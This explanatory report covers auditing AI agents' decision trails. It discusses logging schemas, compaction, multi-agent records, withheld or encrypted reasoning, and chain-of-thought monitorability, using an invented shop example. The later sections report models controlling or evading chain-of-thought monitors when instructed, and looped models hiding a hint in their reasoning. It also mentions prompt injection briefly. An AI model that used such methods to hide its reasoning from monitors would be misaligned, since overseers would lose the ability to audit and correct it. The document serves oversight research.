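# Auditing the decision trails of AI agents: what can be logged, explained and verified

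## What is an agent's decision trail, and why is a long one hard to audit?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop so that it can call tools, see the results and keep working towards a goal. Its tools may search the web, run commands on a computer or change entries in a company's database. Organisations are starting to give agents work that affects other people. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) uses the example of a bank that automates loan approvals. Anyone who has to answer questions about what such an agent did needs its decision trail, which is everything on record that bears on why the agent took an action. This includes the inputs the model received, the reasoning it wrote, the results its tools returned, any approvals people gave and any messages from other agents.

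An engineer can often reproduce a failure in conventional software by running the program again. This rarely works with agents, because a model's output varies from run to run and the websites and databases it works with change in the meantime. Huo and colleagues point out that a test of an agent may pass once and fail the next time even though nobody has changed the system. The stored trail is therefore often the only evidence of what happened in the original run.

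### How an agent run works

The model only reads and writes text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The harness first assembles the model's input: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on what the agent may do and where it is working, and finally the user's request. The model processes all this as tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. It then writes some reasoning and either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to run. If the model writes a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the call and its result to the end of the input, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user without a tool call.

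A step is one model output, together with the tool call or message it produces and the result that comes back. A run's trajectory is its full sequence of steps, and the transcript is the stored text of that trajectory.

In an invented example, an online shop gives an agent a night's backlog of customer emails. One customer has two open orders, a lamp (order 5182) and a pushchair (order 5347). She asks the shop to cancel the first one she placed, which was the lamp, but the agent cancels the pushchair.

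| Step | What happens | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness sends the instructions, the tool descriptions and the emails | The model's first input |
| 30 | The order system returns the customer's two orders, newest first. The agent takes the top row for her first order and notes that it should cancel 5347 | The returned list and the agent's reasoning |
| 140 | The input is nearly full, so a summary replaces the earlier steps. It keeps the note about 5347 and drops the list | The summary, plus the old text if the harness kept a copy |
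| 260 | The agent asks a second agent whether 5347 can still be cancelled. The second agent finds the parcel in the warehouse and answers yes | Two separate transcripts |
| 400 | The agent calls the cancellation tool with 5347, and the tool reports success | The call and its result |

Each step after the thirtieth is reasonable given the information the agent had at the time, and no tool ever returns an error.

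### How much there is to read

If each of the 400 steps adds 2,500 tokens, the total is a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 50 hours, more than a working week, to read one night's work. About 46 of those hours would be spent on the text between the misreading and the cancellation. This estimate counts each piece of text only once. The harness resends the conversation at every step, so if nothing shortened the input along the way, a log of the raw requests would come to some 200 million tokens, nearly all of it repetition.

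Real collections of transcripts are already too long for people to read in full. *IdeaTrail* (2026), a set of 1,170 runs in which agents develop scientific ideas, contains 92 million tokens of message text. At 20,000 tokens an hour, reading it would take about 4,600 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. The longest single record has about 256,000 tokens, a quarter of the length of the invented run.

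How long agents work unaided depends on what one measures. One widely cited figure is the time horizon that the evaluation organisation METR publishes for each model. It is the length of task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation estimates this human time for each task and fits a curve to the agent's chance of success at each length. An agent may finish the same task much faster, so its time horizon is not its running time, although the two are easily confused.

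Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from when the agent starts work to when it stops or a user interrupts it. Half of all turns lasted under about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes a few months before. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a much longer overnight run, in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of a phone app in 14.6 hours while another agent approved the plans and merged the finished work. The model was active for only 26% of that time, or just under four hours. The number of steps and tokens is therefore a better guide to the size of an audit than running time.

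### What length changes

A long trail takes more time to read, and it also makes causes harder to find, because an action's cause may lie hundreds of steps before it. A conventional program often stops with an error message where it fails, whereas an agent that has misunderstood something usually carries on. Huo and colleagues describe how an early reasoning error can pass from step to step and become visible only at the end. An auditor of the shop's agent would start at step 400 and find a cancellation that agrees with the agent's notes, which in turn agree with the summary. The auditor would have to trace the run back to step 30 to find any inconsistency.

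Some failures start later. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,243 failed runs of agents that answer questions by searching the web, and experts marked the earliest error that established the failure in each run. That error fell in the final third of the run in 45.9% of cases, compared with 33% if the errors were evenly spread, though more than half still came earlier. The sample may make auditing look easier than it is, because it includes only failures whose origin an annotator could identify from the transcript.

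Most of a transcript is also text that the agent didn't write. Liang and colleagues found that their failed runs averaged 65,100 tokens, of which 49,100 were tool results and 15,300 were reasoning. In the same proportions, the shop's million-token run would contain roughly 235,000 tokens of reasoning, which would take about 12 hours to read. Search agents take in whole web pages, so tool results may well make up a smaller share in other kinds of work. But an auditor who skipped the tool results here would miss the error, because the agent's reasoning at step 30, that the customer's first order is 5347, looks sensible until someone compares it with the list.

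Compaction causes a less obvious difficulty. Every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens it can handle in one call, and Bolin notes that an agent may use it up by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing it with a shorter list of items. In an early version, the model wrote a plain-language summary. Now OpenAI's servers return a list that includes an encrypted item, which the model can use but the user cannot read.

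After compaction, the transcript and the model's input differ. If the harness discarded the old text, the auditor of the shop's agent can't see the order list and so can't find the misreading. If the harness kept it, the auditor may wrongly conclude that the agent had the correct list in its input at step 400 and ignored it, when it had only the summary. To judge an action fairly, an auditor needs to know what was in the input at that step, not just what came earlier in the run.

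Sub-agents spread one decision over several transcripts. To reconstruct the night's work, Blahunka needed the history of changes to the code and 34 records from two companies' products: the manager agent's session, the transcripts of 11 agents that wrote code, 11 reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus and 11 logs from Codex. Blahunka gave them all to another agent to analyse, and that agent estimated that it would assign about 10% of the time to the wrong activity. This was an easy case, because the features were built one after another and a single developer had every file. A company that supplies the model to other firms' agents may see far less. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to group separate requests to its public interface into sessions, so it has to study those tool calls one at a time.

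A split record can also make a decision look better supported than it was. In the invented run, the second agent's answer at step 260 reads like an independent confirmation. Its own transcript would show that it received an order number and never saw the customer's email. It checked whether the shop could cancel order 5347, but nobody had asked it to judge whether cancelling was the right decision.

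### Three questions for an audit

An auditor of the cancelled order has to find out what happened, why it happened, and whether the record of it is true, and each of these questions needs different evidence.

What happened is the easiest part to establish. The agent called the cancellation tool with order 5347 at a certain time, using certain permissions, and the tool reported success. The shop's own order database should contain a matching entry, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the transcript alone.

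In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow from aviation and other safety-critical fields the idea that an accident has a chain of causes. They look for flaws in how the agent understood, decided or acted, which they call cognitive errors, and then for the contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information available) and system factors (such as training, standing instructions and the harness) behind them. The misreading at step 30 is a cognitive error. It may have happened because the order system listed the newest order first without indicating this, or because the harness cut off the column with the dates. Ezell and colleagues mention a similar case, a coding agent that might fail to fix a bug because its harness does not show it all the error messages. Each cause needs a different remedy, so a shop that blamed the model and replaced it could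 see the same mistake the following week. The transcript alone may not reveal the cause, which is why Ezell and colleagues also call for documentation of the system and information about its tools.

A true record must be both unaltered and complete. Someone may have changed the entry for step 30 after the customer complained. Or every entry may be exactly as the harness wrote it, but the log may be missing a second email in which the customer named the pushchair after all. If the log included that email, the cancellation would no longer look like a mistake.

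Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. An unaltered log can contain reasoning that had little to do with the action, and a correct explanation can be stored in a file that the agent's operator could edit.

### Audits, live monitoring and dashboards

Live monitoring uses much of the same material as an audit, but it happens during the run, when someone can still stop the agent. A monitor at step 30 has no way to see that a cancellation is coming, and one at step 400 has little time to review a million tokens. An auditor knows the outcome and can spend weeks reviewing the trail, but the audit can't restore the cancelled order.

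People also tend to loosen their live supervision of an agent as they gain experience with it. According to Anthropic, new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They still watch the agent, but they step in when something looks wrong instead of approving every action. That kind of supervision would not have caught the shop's cancellation, which would not have looked wrong to anyone watching.

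Performance dashboards serve another purpose, which engineers call observability. Products such as LangSmith and Langfuse record model calls, tool calls and response times so that engineers can find out why a system is slow or failing. For the invented run, such a dashboard might show 400 completed steps, normal response times and no errors. The underlying data could help an auditor a great deal if it preserves the links between steps. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) distinguishes auditability from observability on the grounds that harm comes from a sequence of actions, so the record has to keep in order what the agent retrieved, which rules the software checked, whom the agent consulted and where the command ran. The two also differ in who has to be convinced. Engineers have little reason to suspect the data on their own dashboard, while a customer in a dispute with the shop has good reason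 to ask who could have changed it.

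## What must be recorded to reconstruct an action?

To reconstruct the cancellation, an auditor needs to know what the model proposed, what the harness did in response, what changed in the shop's systems and what information the model had at the time. The harness has to record most of this during the run. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, explains that if nobody logs where a note came from when the agent saves it, an auditor can inspect only the note's current content and has to guess how it led to a past action.

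### Eight fields for one action

A schema is a fixed list of fields that each log entry must contain. *Agent Flight Recorder* proposes one with eight fields per action. The table fills them in for step 400 of the shop's run, with a few more invented details.

Some of the entries are hashes, which are short fingerprints that software computes from text or code. Any change to the original gives a different hash, so an auditor can use one to confirm that a copy is genuine, but can't recover a lost text from it.

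| Field | What it holds | Entry for step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | Cancel order 5347 |
| Policy evaluation | The rules the software checked, their version and the verdicts | "Parcel still in the warehouse", version 3: allow |
| Human approval | Who approved the action, when, and what the approver saw | None, as the shop doesn't require approval |
| Execution | The command that ran, with its exact parameters | A request to the order system to cancel 5347 |
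| Effects | What changed, or the error that came back | Order 5347 went from "packed" to "cancelled" |
| Context provenance | The documents and tool results behind the action, and whether it ran on a live or a test system | The second agent's answer from step 260; the live shop |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent software, its tools and any add-ons | Hashes of the harness and the cancellation tool |
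| Delegation | Which other agent asked for the action, and what authority it passed on | Empty |

Intent and execution are separate fields because the harness sits between the model and the tool. If the model had proposed cancelling 5182 and the harness had sent 5347, the harness would have caused the error. Here the two entries match, so the model chose the wrong order. The approval field includes the text shown to the approver so that an auditor can judge whether the approver could have caught the mistake. An employee who had clicked "yes" on "Cancel order 5347?" could not have known from that text that the customer meant the lamp.

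Separate fields also make a long log easier to search. In a test of the Flight Recorder, its developers planted failures in simulated runs, then looked for them with keyword searches of plain logs and with queries of the fields. A keyword search for one rule check returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while the field query returned only the right entry. The developers wrote both the failures and the queries, so the test shows that fields help an auditor who already knows what to look for. They also compared their system with plain text logs, not with a mature auditing product.

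### Why a list of actions is not enough

All eight entries for step 400 look correct. An auditor who had only the sequence of tool calls would see the agent look up a customer's orders, check whether it could cancel order 5347 and then cancel it. The same sequence would appear if the customer had asked to cancel the pushchair, or if another email in the backlog had contained a planted instruction to cancel that order, an attack known as prompt injection. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to see the model's input.

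The context provenance field helps with this only to a point. By step 400, a summary had replaced the order list from step 30 in the model's input, so a field that lists the sources in use at step 400 would lead the auditor to the summary at best. The recorder can log everything in the input, but finding out which sources the model relied on takes a separate test.

Many of the rules an agent should follow also exist only as text in its input. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that 84–96% of the security rules in agents' instruction files had no control enforcing them. If the shop's instructions told the agent to compare order dates before cancelling anything, but no software enforced this, the policy field would not record the rule. Only the input would show that the agent had received it.

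### What the model saw

The most useful addition to the eight fields is therefore the exact input at each model call: the standing instructions, tool descriptions, messages and tool results, in the order the harness sent them. The order system's own log can't replace this record, because it might contain the full order list with dates even if the harness removed the date column before passing the list to the model. An auditor who compared only the customer's email with that log would blame the model for ignoring dates it never received.

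For each compaction, the harness should keep the original text, the summary that replaced it, and the point at which the replacement happened. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends also recording which identifiers and important constraints survived, with a pointer to the full transcript and a hash of it. Ordinary software can compare the identifiers, but only a model can judge whether a constraint survived in different words. In the shop's run, the comparison at step 140 would show that order number 5347 remained and 5182 disappeared. This proves little by itself, since a summary of a whole night's emails drops many order numbers. But an auditor who already knew that the customer wanted to cancel 5182 would learn where that number dropped out of the agent's context.

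If the agent saves notes for later runs, the same paper recommends recording what each note is based on and who wrote it. An auditor can then trace a forbidden action back through the note to the untrusted text that led to it. This matters because a misreading one night could cause a wrong cancellation a week later, in a run whose own log contains no error.

The record also needs to identify the model and its settings, and the Flight Recorder's eight fields include neither. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software, describes fields for both. One field holds the name of the model the harness requested and another the name of the model that answered, because a general name such as "gpt-4" can lead to a more specific version. Other fields hold sampling settings such as temperature, which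 control how random the choice of each token is. Another holds the seed, a number that sets the starting point for those random choices. According to the conventions, using the same seed only makes the same result more likely. With the input, model version and settings, an auditor can rerun the model under the same conditions and see how often it makes the same choice, but can't count on reproducing the original run.

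In the OpenTelemetry format, the record of each retrieved document should include at least an identifier and a relevance score. A web page or stock list may change before the audit, so the harness also needs to keep a copy of its text.

### Whether to log the reasoning

The Flight Recorder deliberately leaves the model's reasoning out of its intent field. Its developers say that reasoning text varies between providers and model versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid logging it. However, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Transparency in Agentic AI* that a developer needs an agent's reasoning traces and decision points to find out why its planning went wrong.

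The shop's run supports keeping the agent's reasoning. The reasoning at step 30 is the only text that connects "the first one she placed" with the top row of the list. Without it, an auditor could suspect that the agent had misunderstood the sort order, but the agent might equally have confused two customers or copied the wrong number. The shop would fix each of these errors differently.

The reasoning also became part of the model's later input. The note about 5347 went into the summary at step 140, and the agent acted on it at step 400. A log without reasoning would lack some of the information that later steps depended on, even if it contained every email and tool result.

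The first two objections can be answered. Reasoning varies in form, which is a good reason not to build automatic checks around its wording, but the harness can still save the text as it arrives. Privacy matters, but the emails and order records that an auditor needs anyway contain the same personal details. The contractual objection is harder to answer, because an operator can't solve it by designing better logs. Some providers also return reasoning only in encrypted or summarised form.

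Logging the reasoning doesn't establish that it produced the action, but it lets someone examine that question later. The sensible compromise is to keep the reasoning text in a separate store with stricter access and put only a reference and a hash in the main log. The Flight Recorder already stores the detailed content of events separately and can encrypt it, so it would need little change to hold reasoning too.

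### Two other formats

Sharif (2026) proposes a logging format in *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is one person's proposal and not a standard, and its March version expired on September 29, 2026.

Each record in the draft has 11 mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the session, the type of action and its outcome. The seven types of action include tool calls, tool responses, decisions and delegations to other agents. Each record also contains a hash of the previous one, which helps reveal later changes.

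To protect privacy, the draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records and allows tool parameters and reasoning only as hashes. The shop's log would show that the agent called the cancellation tool at step 400 and that the outcome was "success", but not which order it cancelled. An auditor who suspected order 5347 could hash the parameters for that order and compare the result with the logged hash. If the parameters contained only an order number, anyone with the log could also try every possible number until one matched, so the hash would protect the customer's privacy less than it seems to. Sharif lets operators keep the raw data in a separate system linked to the log, but this is optional, and without that system nobody could reconstruct the cancellation.

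The OpenTelemetry conventions leave out much the same information by default, for different reasons. They describe a run as a set of spans, each a timed record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. Instructions, inputs and outputs are often sensitive and large, so software that follows the conventions should record them only if the operator chooses to. Tool arguments and results are also optional. With the default settings, the shop would have the dashboard view of step 400: which tool ran, how long it took and whether it returned an error.

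Even with every logging option turned on, the log may not contain an exact copy of the input. The conventions let software shorten messages and let operators add code that changes them before they are stored. There are good reasons to do this, such as removing card numbers, but an auditor needs to know if a message was altered.

| What an auditor needs | Agent Flight Recorder | Sharif's draft | OpenTelemetry, mid-2026 |
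|---|---|---|---|
| The order number in the call | Yes | Only as a hash | Optional |
| The model's full input | References and hashes for some sources | Optional hash | Optional |
| Reasoning | Excluded | Optional hash | Token count, with no separate field for the text |
| Model version | No field | Optional | Yes |
| Rule checks and human approval | A field for each | Policy reference, escalations and overrides | No field |
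| Compaction | No field | No record type | No field |

The OpenTelemetry column is based on the project's attribute list, *Gen AI*, and may already be out of date. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 to revise and version them independently. As of August 21, they were still marked as in development and had no official release. Other schemas have gaps too. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, finds that few schemas cover reasoning, retrieval, tool calls, memory, messages between agents and outside effects together.

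Companies are adopting the OpenTelemetry format anyway. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added it to its developer platform in October as a public beta. *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (OpenTelemetry, 2026) reports that fitting the conventions to each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time. The OpenTelemetry project is testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the result.

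### Ordering and linking the work of several agents

An agent may make several tool calls at once, and it may hand work to other agents that run at the same time, so timestamps alone don't show which steps depended on which. Suppose the shop's agent requests two customers' order histories together, and the second customer's arrives first. Someone reading a simple numbered log might think the agent read one history before deciding to request the other.

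The Flight Recorder numbers every event using a single counter and can also tag events that ran in parallel. The numbers show the order in which the recorder received the events, and the tag indicates that this order is not evidence that one event caused another. The developers assumed that about 15% of events in their simulated runs would overlap with others.

Sharif's draft allows only one unbranched sequence of records per session. If an agent splits its work into parallel paths, each path becomes a new session, and the delegation record in the original session must name that session. Every agent timestamps its records with its own clock, so the draft requires an alert when a clock drifts by more than 100 milliseconds. The draft also suggests using the delegation records to line up the separate logs.

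In OpenTelemetry, a span can include a link to the span that started it, and all the spans in a run can share a conversation identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines separate fields for the agent's name, identifier and version. Honeycomb, a monitoring software company, requires the conversation identifier on every span in a conversation and tells customers to give each agent a unique name. The shared identifier groups the records, but the auditor still needs the links between individual events to see who asked whom to do what.

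At step 260, for example, the second agent's log entry should identify the shop's agent as the requester and point to the exact request. The Flight Recorder links the two with a hash of the requesting event, so an auditor who has both logs can check that they refer to the same request. The entry also records how much authority the first agent passed on, here only permission to check the status of one order. If the second agent belonged to another company, such as the warehouse operator, the shop would need that company's log as well.

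### How much storage this takes

Storage costs are a common objection to full records. CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026), from the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, describes the output of a coding agent as a "wall of text" that is expensive to store and hard to understand. Storing the same text repeatedly can account for most of this cost.

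A token takes up roughly 4.5 bytes as plain text. For the shop's run of 400 steps and a million tokens, this gives the following approximate sizes before compression:

| What the harness keeps | Size |
|---|---|
| One Flight Recorder entry per step, without the underlying text | 0.2 MB |
| Each piece of text once | 4.5 MB |
| The full input at every call, with compaction every 140 steps | 300 MB |
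| The full input at every call, without compaction | 900 MB |

The first row uses 512 bytes per event, which the Flight Recorder's developers measured in simulated runs. Sharif estimates 500 to 2,000 bytes per record, so two records per step would take 0.4 to 1.6 MB. Runs in which the agent works from screenshots would need far more space.

Since version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's format, the record of each model call can include the whole conversation up to that point. Earlier versions logged each message as a separate event, which made long conversations hard to search, according to the database vendor Greptime (2026). An auditor can now read the input to step 400 directly from its record, but the log contains hundreds of copies of the same messages.

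A harness can avoid most of this duplication and still preserve every input exactly by storing each piece of text once and recording, for each call, only what it added to the previous input. After a compaction, it records the new starting point. It can also save a 32-byte hash of the complete input at each call, which adds only about 13 kilobytes over 400 calls. An auditor can then rebuild the input at step 400 and use the hash to check that nothing is missing or out of order.

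The OpenTelemetry conventions recommend a similar approach for production systems, with the content in external storage and references to it in the spans. A common format for those references is still on the conventions' to-do list, so each operator has to devise its own. If the shop ran its agent every night, storing each piece once would take about 1.6 GB a year, compared with about 330 GB for full copies without compaction.

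## Which parts of the reasoning are missing from the record, and can they be recovered?

A harness can save every request and reply and still capture little of the model's reasoning. Providers withhold much of what their models write before answering, and models also work some things out without writing them down. An auditor who finds no reasoning at step 30 of the shop's run would want to know why it is missing, because the provider may still have text it withheld, but unwritten computation exists only as numbers inside the model while it runs.

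### Reasoning that the provider withholds

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before it answers or acts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give customers who build on their models at most a summary of it.

According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, replies contain an encrypted copy of the full reasoning and a text field that can hold a summary written by a different model. On Anthropic's newest models, the field stays empty unless the operator asks for the summary, and no setting returns the full reasoning in readable form. OpenAI also makes summaries optional, according to its mid-2026 guide, *Reasoning models*, and customers whose conversations it doesn't store can request the encrypted reasoning. Google sends an encrypted signature with every reasoning step. It may also send a summary, but this can be empty, according to its *Gemini thinking*.

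A summary may leave out what an auditor needs. For example, a summary of step 30 might keep the conclusion that the customer wants to cancel order 5347 but omit that the agent took this from the top row of the list. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but the model that writes them may not classify an assumption the agent made in passing as a key idea.

The log still records how much text is missing. In an example from OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens in a reply are reasoning that the customer never sees.

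Withheld reasoning also leaves a gap in the record of the model's input. While an agent is calling tools, the harness has to send the encrypted reasoning blocks back with each new request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt them for the model. A harness that saves its requests exactly has everything it sent, but can't read the encrypted part. If an operator switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 in the middle of a run, Anthropic's servers drop the earlier reasoning, because Opus 5.5 can't read it. The saved requests would still look complete, even though some of the blocks in them never reached the model.

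### Who can read the original, and for how long

The providers can read the chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's most capable public model at its release in September, describes automated monitoring of every request in which a customer's agent can use tools. OpenAI modelled this monitoring on its internal system, which covers full trajectories, including the chain of thought.

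Some outside evaluators also get access to raw reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that several developers gave it to METR for a risk assessment, under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said it may grant similar access for specific safety checks. Ordinary customers have had fewer options. An October 2025 version of Anthropic's guide *Extended thinking* told those who needed the full text "in rare cases" to contact the sales team.

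Davies and Bearman give two reasons for keeping the reasoning text secret. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Both are reasons not to publish it, but neither rules out showing it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

Neither Anthropic's guide nor OpenAI's specifies how long the company keeps the readable text. For customers who have opted out of storage, the encrypted copy in their own log may be the only one left. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, explains that providers send out the encrypted blocks partly so that these customers can continue the conversation themselves. An August update to the post reports that other researchers have since built a working attack on encrypted reasoning, so operators should protect stored blocks as carefully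 as the rest of the log.

The operator has reason to keep the blocks even though it can't read them, since the provider might agree to decrypt them for an investigation. An auditor can also use them to continue a run from the middle, although an unrelated customer account can't use blocks from some of Anthropic's newest models. These models also check whether anyone has changed the earlier conversation. If an auditor edited the customer's email to see whether the agent would then choose the lamp, Anthropic's servers could reject the request because the reasoning blocks after the email no longer matched it.

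### What an operator can do about it

The simplest remedy is to turn summaries on, which costs nothing extra because Anthropic already bills for the full reasoning. Several newer Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls, which the operator can receive in summarized form. The models write these updates for the person watching the agent and can skip them, so a log shouldn't depend on them. Asking for the reasoning in the answer is also unreliable, as Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse such requests.

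The shop could instead require a short justification whenever the agent decides which order to cancel. At step 30 the agent might have written "her first order, top row of the list", and the mistake would have been easy to spot. A similar field in the cancellation tool would have come too late, because by step 400 the agent had only its own note to cite. A justification is also new text, so it may differ from the reasoning that led to the choice.

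Operators who need the original reasoning can use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its weights (the numbers set during training) so that anyone can run it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers the company's open-weight models, which return their full reasoning to whoever runs them. However, an operator may have to give up some capability to get a complete record.

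### Computation that never becomes text

Even the full chain of thought may not contain the step an auditor is looking for. A model produces each token by passing its input through a stack of layers that transform long lists of numbers, and it doesn't record the intermediate steps of a pass as text. To solve difficult problems, models used to have to write down intermediate results and read them back, but newer models can do more before they write anything.

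*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how long a task Astra can complete without a chain of thought, measured by the time a human would need. The estimated time horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks used, and those were too easy to reveal its limit.

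The misreading at step 30 came from matching "the first one she placed" to one of two rows. A person does that in a few seconds, far less than 15 minutes, so a current model could easily make the choice, rightly or wrongly, without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

### What the developers report about their newest models

OpenAI found that Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is the degree to which a reader of the chain of thought can predict or detect what the model does. To measure it, OpenAI gave a second model Astra's reasoning, its actions or the full record, and asked questions with known answers. In some tests, the researchers planted a hint in the task, and the second model had to judge whether the hint had changed Astra's answer.

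When it could read only the reasoning, the second model did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which leave out evidence and are more often empty or nearly empty. When the researchers compared chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests. In others it remained because Astra gave a reason for its answer that appeared unrelated to the planted hint.

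Astra's actions, however, revealed more than Sol's. In two of the tests, this was because Astra's final answers mentioned the hint more often. OpenAI attributes some of the other gains to the monitor's errors on Sol, so those gains don't show that Astra has become more open. Even with the full record, the monitor generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, so an auditor can't assume that more informative actions make up for thinner reasoning.

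Astra can also control what its chain of thought looks like. OpenAI told models to follow rules such as writing their reasoning only in lowercase letters. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. An auditor of that run would have a complete, readable chain of thought that contained nothing about the answer.

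Astra wrote this because the researchers told it to, so the result doesn't show it would do so unprompted. OpenAI reports that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, but found no sign that it could conceal reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text. Even so, *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

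The other two developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised concerns like OpenAI's, especially about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. It found that Claude Mythos 5.1, when given the most effective prompt, could control its chain of thought slightly better than an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic released version 5.1 in September and has since released 5.2. Google DeepMind calls monitoring Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models". It also describes the model's reasoning as legible and informative, and found that, after accounting for length, the model showed no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

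These reports show the same direction of change, but their numbers aren't comparable because each company uses its own tests and definitions. The numbers are also averages over test tasks, so they can't show whether the reasoning at a particular step is complete.

### Looped models

A looped architecture could explain part of Astra's result. An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once. A looped model passes it through the same layers several times before producing the next token, so it does more computation per token without needing more weights.

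*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) expresses this as an effective depth of *L* × *T* for a model that has *L* layers and runs all of them *T* times. Ouro-2.6B, an open looped model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, so its effective depth is 192.

Media reports have suggested that Astra has a looped design, and *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* treats this as fact. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it. Wang and colleagues call the claim speculation and mention a simpler explanation, that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so needs less text to correct them.

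Wang and colleagues tested the effect of looping directly by increasing the number of loops in small Ouro models. They gave the models questions along with the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, and a monitor checked whether the chain of thought disclosed that the model had used it. When they told the smaller model to hide the guess, going from four to eight loops reduced the monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on the other five tasks did not decline consistently.

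They also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that looped models are systematically harder to monitor. So more loops can make the reasoning less revealing, at least when a model is trying to hide something, but a looped design doesn't guarantee it. It is unclear how far this applies to Astra, because the two Ouro models have only 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights and all the evidence on varying the loops comes from that one family.

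An auditor can't tell from a transcript whether a model loops. Greenblatt and colleagues, whose proposal Davies and Bearman describe, want developers to publish a figure they call opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can perform without readable intermediate steps. Extra loops would raise this figure. If outsiders verified it, an auditor would have some idea of how much reasoning could be missing between two lines of the transcript.

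### Five conditions for relying on the reasoning

Davies and Bearman list five conditions that must all hold for a chain of thought to be useful for monitoring. For each condition, they propose something developers should disclose. They then checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026, and gave all three companies the same marks.

| Condition | Proposed disclosure | Mark for each company |
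|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Access for qualified outsiders to the raw text and to details of the model's design | Partial |
| It is in readable human language | A legibility score from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| It reflects the computation the model performed | Results from several tests of faithfulness | Partial |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses | Partial |
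| The chain of thought adds something to the actions alone | How much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning | Full |

Each condition depends on the one before it, so when several fail at once, the earliest failure shows where the problem began. For example, a high legibility score gives little reassurance if the model no longer needs to write its reasoning down.

The marks are for openness, so a full mark in the last row means that all three companies publish the comparison, however large or small the benefit is. Most of the published results come from the companies' private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend repeating the audit with evaluators who work inside the companies or with an independent verification organisation.

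The first three conditions matter just as much to someone who reads the record afterwards. Even legibility can be hard to achieve. When OpenAI published excerpts of its agents' reasoning from one misalignment case, it printed "plain-language interpretations" next to the originals. Even if the shop persuaded its provider to release the text from step 30, it might need someone to interpret it, and would then have to trust the interpretation.

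### Reading the model's internal numbers

A model's layers produce lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. These exist whether or not the model writes anything, so they are the obvious place to look for computation it doesn't write down.

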